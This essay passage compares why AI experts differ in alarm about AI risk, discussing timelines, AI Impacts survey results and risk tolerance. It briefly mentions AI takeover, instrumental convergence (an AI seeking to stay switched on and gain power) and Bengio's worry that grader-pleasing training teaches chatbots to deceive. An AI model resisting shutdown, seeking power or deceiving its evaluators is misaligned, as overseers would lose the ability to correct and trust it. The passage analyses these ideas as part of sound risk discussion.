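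Tegmark's account of his own change comes closest to separating timelines from other reasons for concern. He told Griffiths that he had always thought we could lose control of AI vastly smarter than us. He was surprised that it had been easier than expected to build AI that could pass for human in conversation, and that people had done so little to prepare. When he wrote *Life 3.0*, which came out in 2017, he couldn't imagine that society would let companies openly announce plans to build superhuman AI. So his timelines got shorter and he lost trust in companies and governments, but his view that control could fail didn't change.

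### Hofstadter and the fear of being overtaken

Faster progress alone may have been almost enough to alarm Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds and machines. In an interview released at the end of June 2023, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI would soon eclipse human beings. On 4 July, The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) counted him among the "AI doomers" and reported that he cited the rapid evolution of AI systems.

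An AI could surpass people without anyone losing control of it or misusing it. It might write better music than any composer and better proofs than any mathematician, and do so only when asked. Hofstadter would still have lost something he cared about, because he had spent his career on what makes human minds special. LeCun had spent his trying to build machines that think, so he would presumably be delighted.

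How much Hofstadter changed his mind is less clear than the headlines suggest, because his public view changed a great deal but his private fear may be much older. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a forum post with excerpts from the interview, recalls that he had "energetically criticized" GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that many readers trusted him as an authority on what such systems couldn't do. It also notes that the interview amplified things he had been saying in private since at least 2014.

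He also worried about people treating language models as reliable authorities on a world the models have never experienced. He thought that if this mistake became common, it would undermine "the very nature of truth" on which society rests. This worry does not depend on short timelines, and it would be most serious if progress stopped while the models were still unreliable.

### Marcus and Amodei

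Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, was alarmed without claiming that human-level AI was near. In late March 2023, he wrote in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that Hinton had started to worry "and so have I". The subtitle says that superintelligence "may or may not be imminent", and that there is a lot to worry about either way. On whether AI would kill us all, he wrote, "I don't know, and you don't either."

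He signed the pause letter that week. Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says* (2023) attributes his decision to concern about misinformation and reports that he feared digital manipulation would make the 2024 election a "train wreck". In Communications of the ACM, he said he also worried about how bad actors might misuse AI, and had endorsed the letter to slow things down and focus research on making AI trustworthy. He didn't sign the extinction statement released two months later, the Taipei Times (2023) reported.

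Marcus had already argued in a 2019 book with Ernest Davis that current approaches weren't leading to AI we could trust. The obvious change since then was that OpenAI and Microsoft were releasing systems built on those approaches to the public. Marcus could therefore become more worried without thinking any better of the models, since part of the danger he saw was that they weren't clever enough.

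Dario Amodei gave a separate timeline for misuse. He testified at the same Senate hearing as Bengio and warned that within two to three years AI might be able to supply the specialist knowledge that most people would need, but lack, to carry out a large biological attack. He said textbooks and search engines don't provide this knowledge. Anthropic had spent about six months studying the question with biosecurity experts.

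The single estimate of 10 to 25% that he gave a podcast in October leaves out that date. It is also a different kind of date from the ones Bengio and Hinton gave, because a model could help with a weapon long before it matched people at most tasks. Someone could therefore agree with Amodei about biology and with LeCun about human-level AI. Two months after the hearing, Bengio cited Amodei's testimony as an example of rapidly growing concern about bioweapons. The testimony shows what Amodei believed in July 2023, but without an earlier forecast from him on the same point, we can't tell whether he had changed his mind.

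### The same chatbots as good news

Progress in language models made some people more hopeful about alignment. In October 2023, Matthew Barnett, an AI forecasting researcher, argued that GPT-4 should be good news for people who had expected human values to be very hard to specify. Given a description of a plan, GPT-4 can usually predict whether ordinary people would find the results acceptable. An AI told to cure cancer could, in principle, use such a model to check its plans and reject any that would kill the patients.

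Some of the people Barnett was criticizing replied that they had always expected a clever AI to understand what we want, and that the hard part was making it care. A con man, for example, understands his victim's wishes without caring about them. Barnett accepted this distinction but argued that people now had a usable description of human values in a computer, and that many earlier writings on the subject had treated getting one as a serious obstacle.

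Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope went further in their November essay *AI is easy to control*, arguing that developers have far more power over a neural network than parents or governments have over a person, because they can inspect and adjust every connection in it. They also expected models to pick up human values early in training, since human writing is full of them. They put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%.

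Bengio and the pair of Belrose and Pope drew nearly opposite conclusions about some of the same methods. In his FAQ, Bengio worried that training chatbots to please the people who grade them might teach them to deceive, while Belrose and Pope saw such training as a tool that already works. Both sides knew how quickly the models were improving, so they disagreed mostly about how hard alignment is.

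Low concern, like high concern, can come from different beliefs. LeCun was calm about language models because he thought they were uncontrollable but would soon be obsolete, while Belrose and Pope thought such models were easy to control. If the models kept improving for another ten years and stayed hard to control, both positions would be hard to defend, but if they kept improving and behaved well, only LeCun would have been wrong.

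(None of these essays is a record of a personal update. Barnett was arguing that other people should change their minds, and Belrose and Pope were defending a position.)

### Thirteen years sooner, and still 5%

AI Impacts has asked large numbers of machine learning researchers about both timelines and extinction. In its 2022 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060. In 2023 the date was 2047. Lovely also reports this 13-year drop, and adds that the median researcher in 2023 saw at least a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe. ("At least" because the answer depended on the wording, and one version of the question got 10%.)

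The median estimate for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power had also been 5% on the same question in 2022, so that estimate stayed the same even though the field's timelines got much shorter in a year.

Researchers could have shortened their timelines without raising their extinction estimates, even if they didn't think alignment had become easier, because the extinction question had no time limit. Someone who was already sure that human-level AI would come eventually had no need to raise their estimate just because the expected date moved from 2060 to 2047, unless they thought that losing 13 years of safety work mattered.

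A median can also stay the same while nearly everyone changes their estimate. Suppose five researchers put the chance of extinction at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. A year later, the first and fifth have swapped estimates, and so have the second and fourth. Four of the five have changed their minds, two of them by 19 percentage points, but the median is still 5%. Rounding also hides small changes, since many people who feel slightly more worried than last year will write 5% again rather than 6%.

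The 2022 survey had 738 respondents and the 2023 survey had 2,778, so most of the second group can't have been in the first. AI Impacts had also widened its invitations from two conferences to six publication venues. The results could therefore have changed a little even if no researcher had changed their mind.

The 13 years aren't a typical researcher's update either, because AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. A few people who changed dramatically could therefore move the date as far as many who changed slightly. The date also depended on the question's wording. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines could do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. Their date was 2116, which was 48 years earlier than in 2022 but still 69 years later than the date for tasks.

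The 2022 survey was conducted that summer, months before ChatGPT came out. Its median was 5%, so at least half of the researchers who answered already put the chance of disaster at 5% or higher, when hardly anyone in the field talked about it. Bengio, laughing, guessed to Lovely that perhaps 0.1% of machine learning researchers used to pay attention to existential risk and that it might now be 5%. If he was roughly right, the share paying attention grew about fiftyfold while the field's median estimate stayed flat.

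Severin Field investigated the reasons for disagreement more directly in a survey of 111 AI experts, published in early 2025. The experts fell into two groups, those who saw AI as a tool that people can control and those who saw it as an agent that people can't. More than three quarters agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal will find it useful to stay switched on and gain power. The least concerned experts tended to know the least about such ideas.

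Reading about AI safety may make people worried, as Bengio said happened to him, or worried people may read more about it. LeCun doesn't fit the pattern, because he argued about instrumental convergence with Russell in 2019 and wasn't alarmed by it.

### What else differs between these people

Comparing experts can show that shorter timelines alone aren't enough to cause alarm, and Marcus's case shows that a person can be alarmed without them. It is much harder to tell which difference between Hinton and LeCun explains why only Hinton is worried, because they differ in many ways besides their views on control.

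They had different employers, for one. LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving away its AI models, and Kahn thought it was probably no coincidence that he opposed rules that would have made this harder. LeCun admitted to TIME that working at Meta coloured his opinion "to some extent". He has since left to run a company of his own, and in May 2026 he was still calling extinction fears wrong and "extremely destructive", according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). So Meta's interests can't have been the only reason for his view. (His new company is a bet on an alternative to language models, which gives him a fresh reason to say that they won't lead to superintelligence.)

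In his September 2023 essay, Bengio named commercial interests as one motive that might shape researchers' opinions. He also wrote that researchers like himself find it hard to accept that work they thought was good for humanity might do severe harm. That difficulty could make LeCun too relaxed about the risk, and Bengio said it had once done the same to him. But it doesn't explain why Bengio came to accept the possibility of severe harm and LeCun did not.

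Starting beliefs also matter, as Ana and Carla showed. Hinton had said in 2015 that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones, and LeCun had rejected that kind of reasoning by 2019. If both had shortened their timelines by 30 years in 2023, we should still have expected them to react differently.

Two people with the same probabilities can still differ in how much risk they will accept. James Koppel, who signed the pause letter, thought a 1% chance of extinction was reason enough not to build powerful AI. Someone slightly more cautious would be alarmed even by Carla's total of 0.6%. LeCun, discussing misuse of open-source models, told TIME that the benefits of a technology can be so overwhelming that "you might want to live with those risks". He added that the trade-off is different for people who believe the risks are existential.
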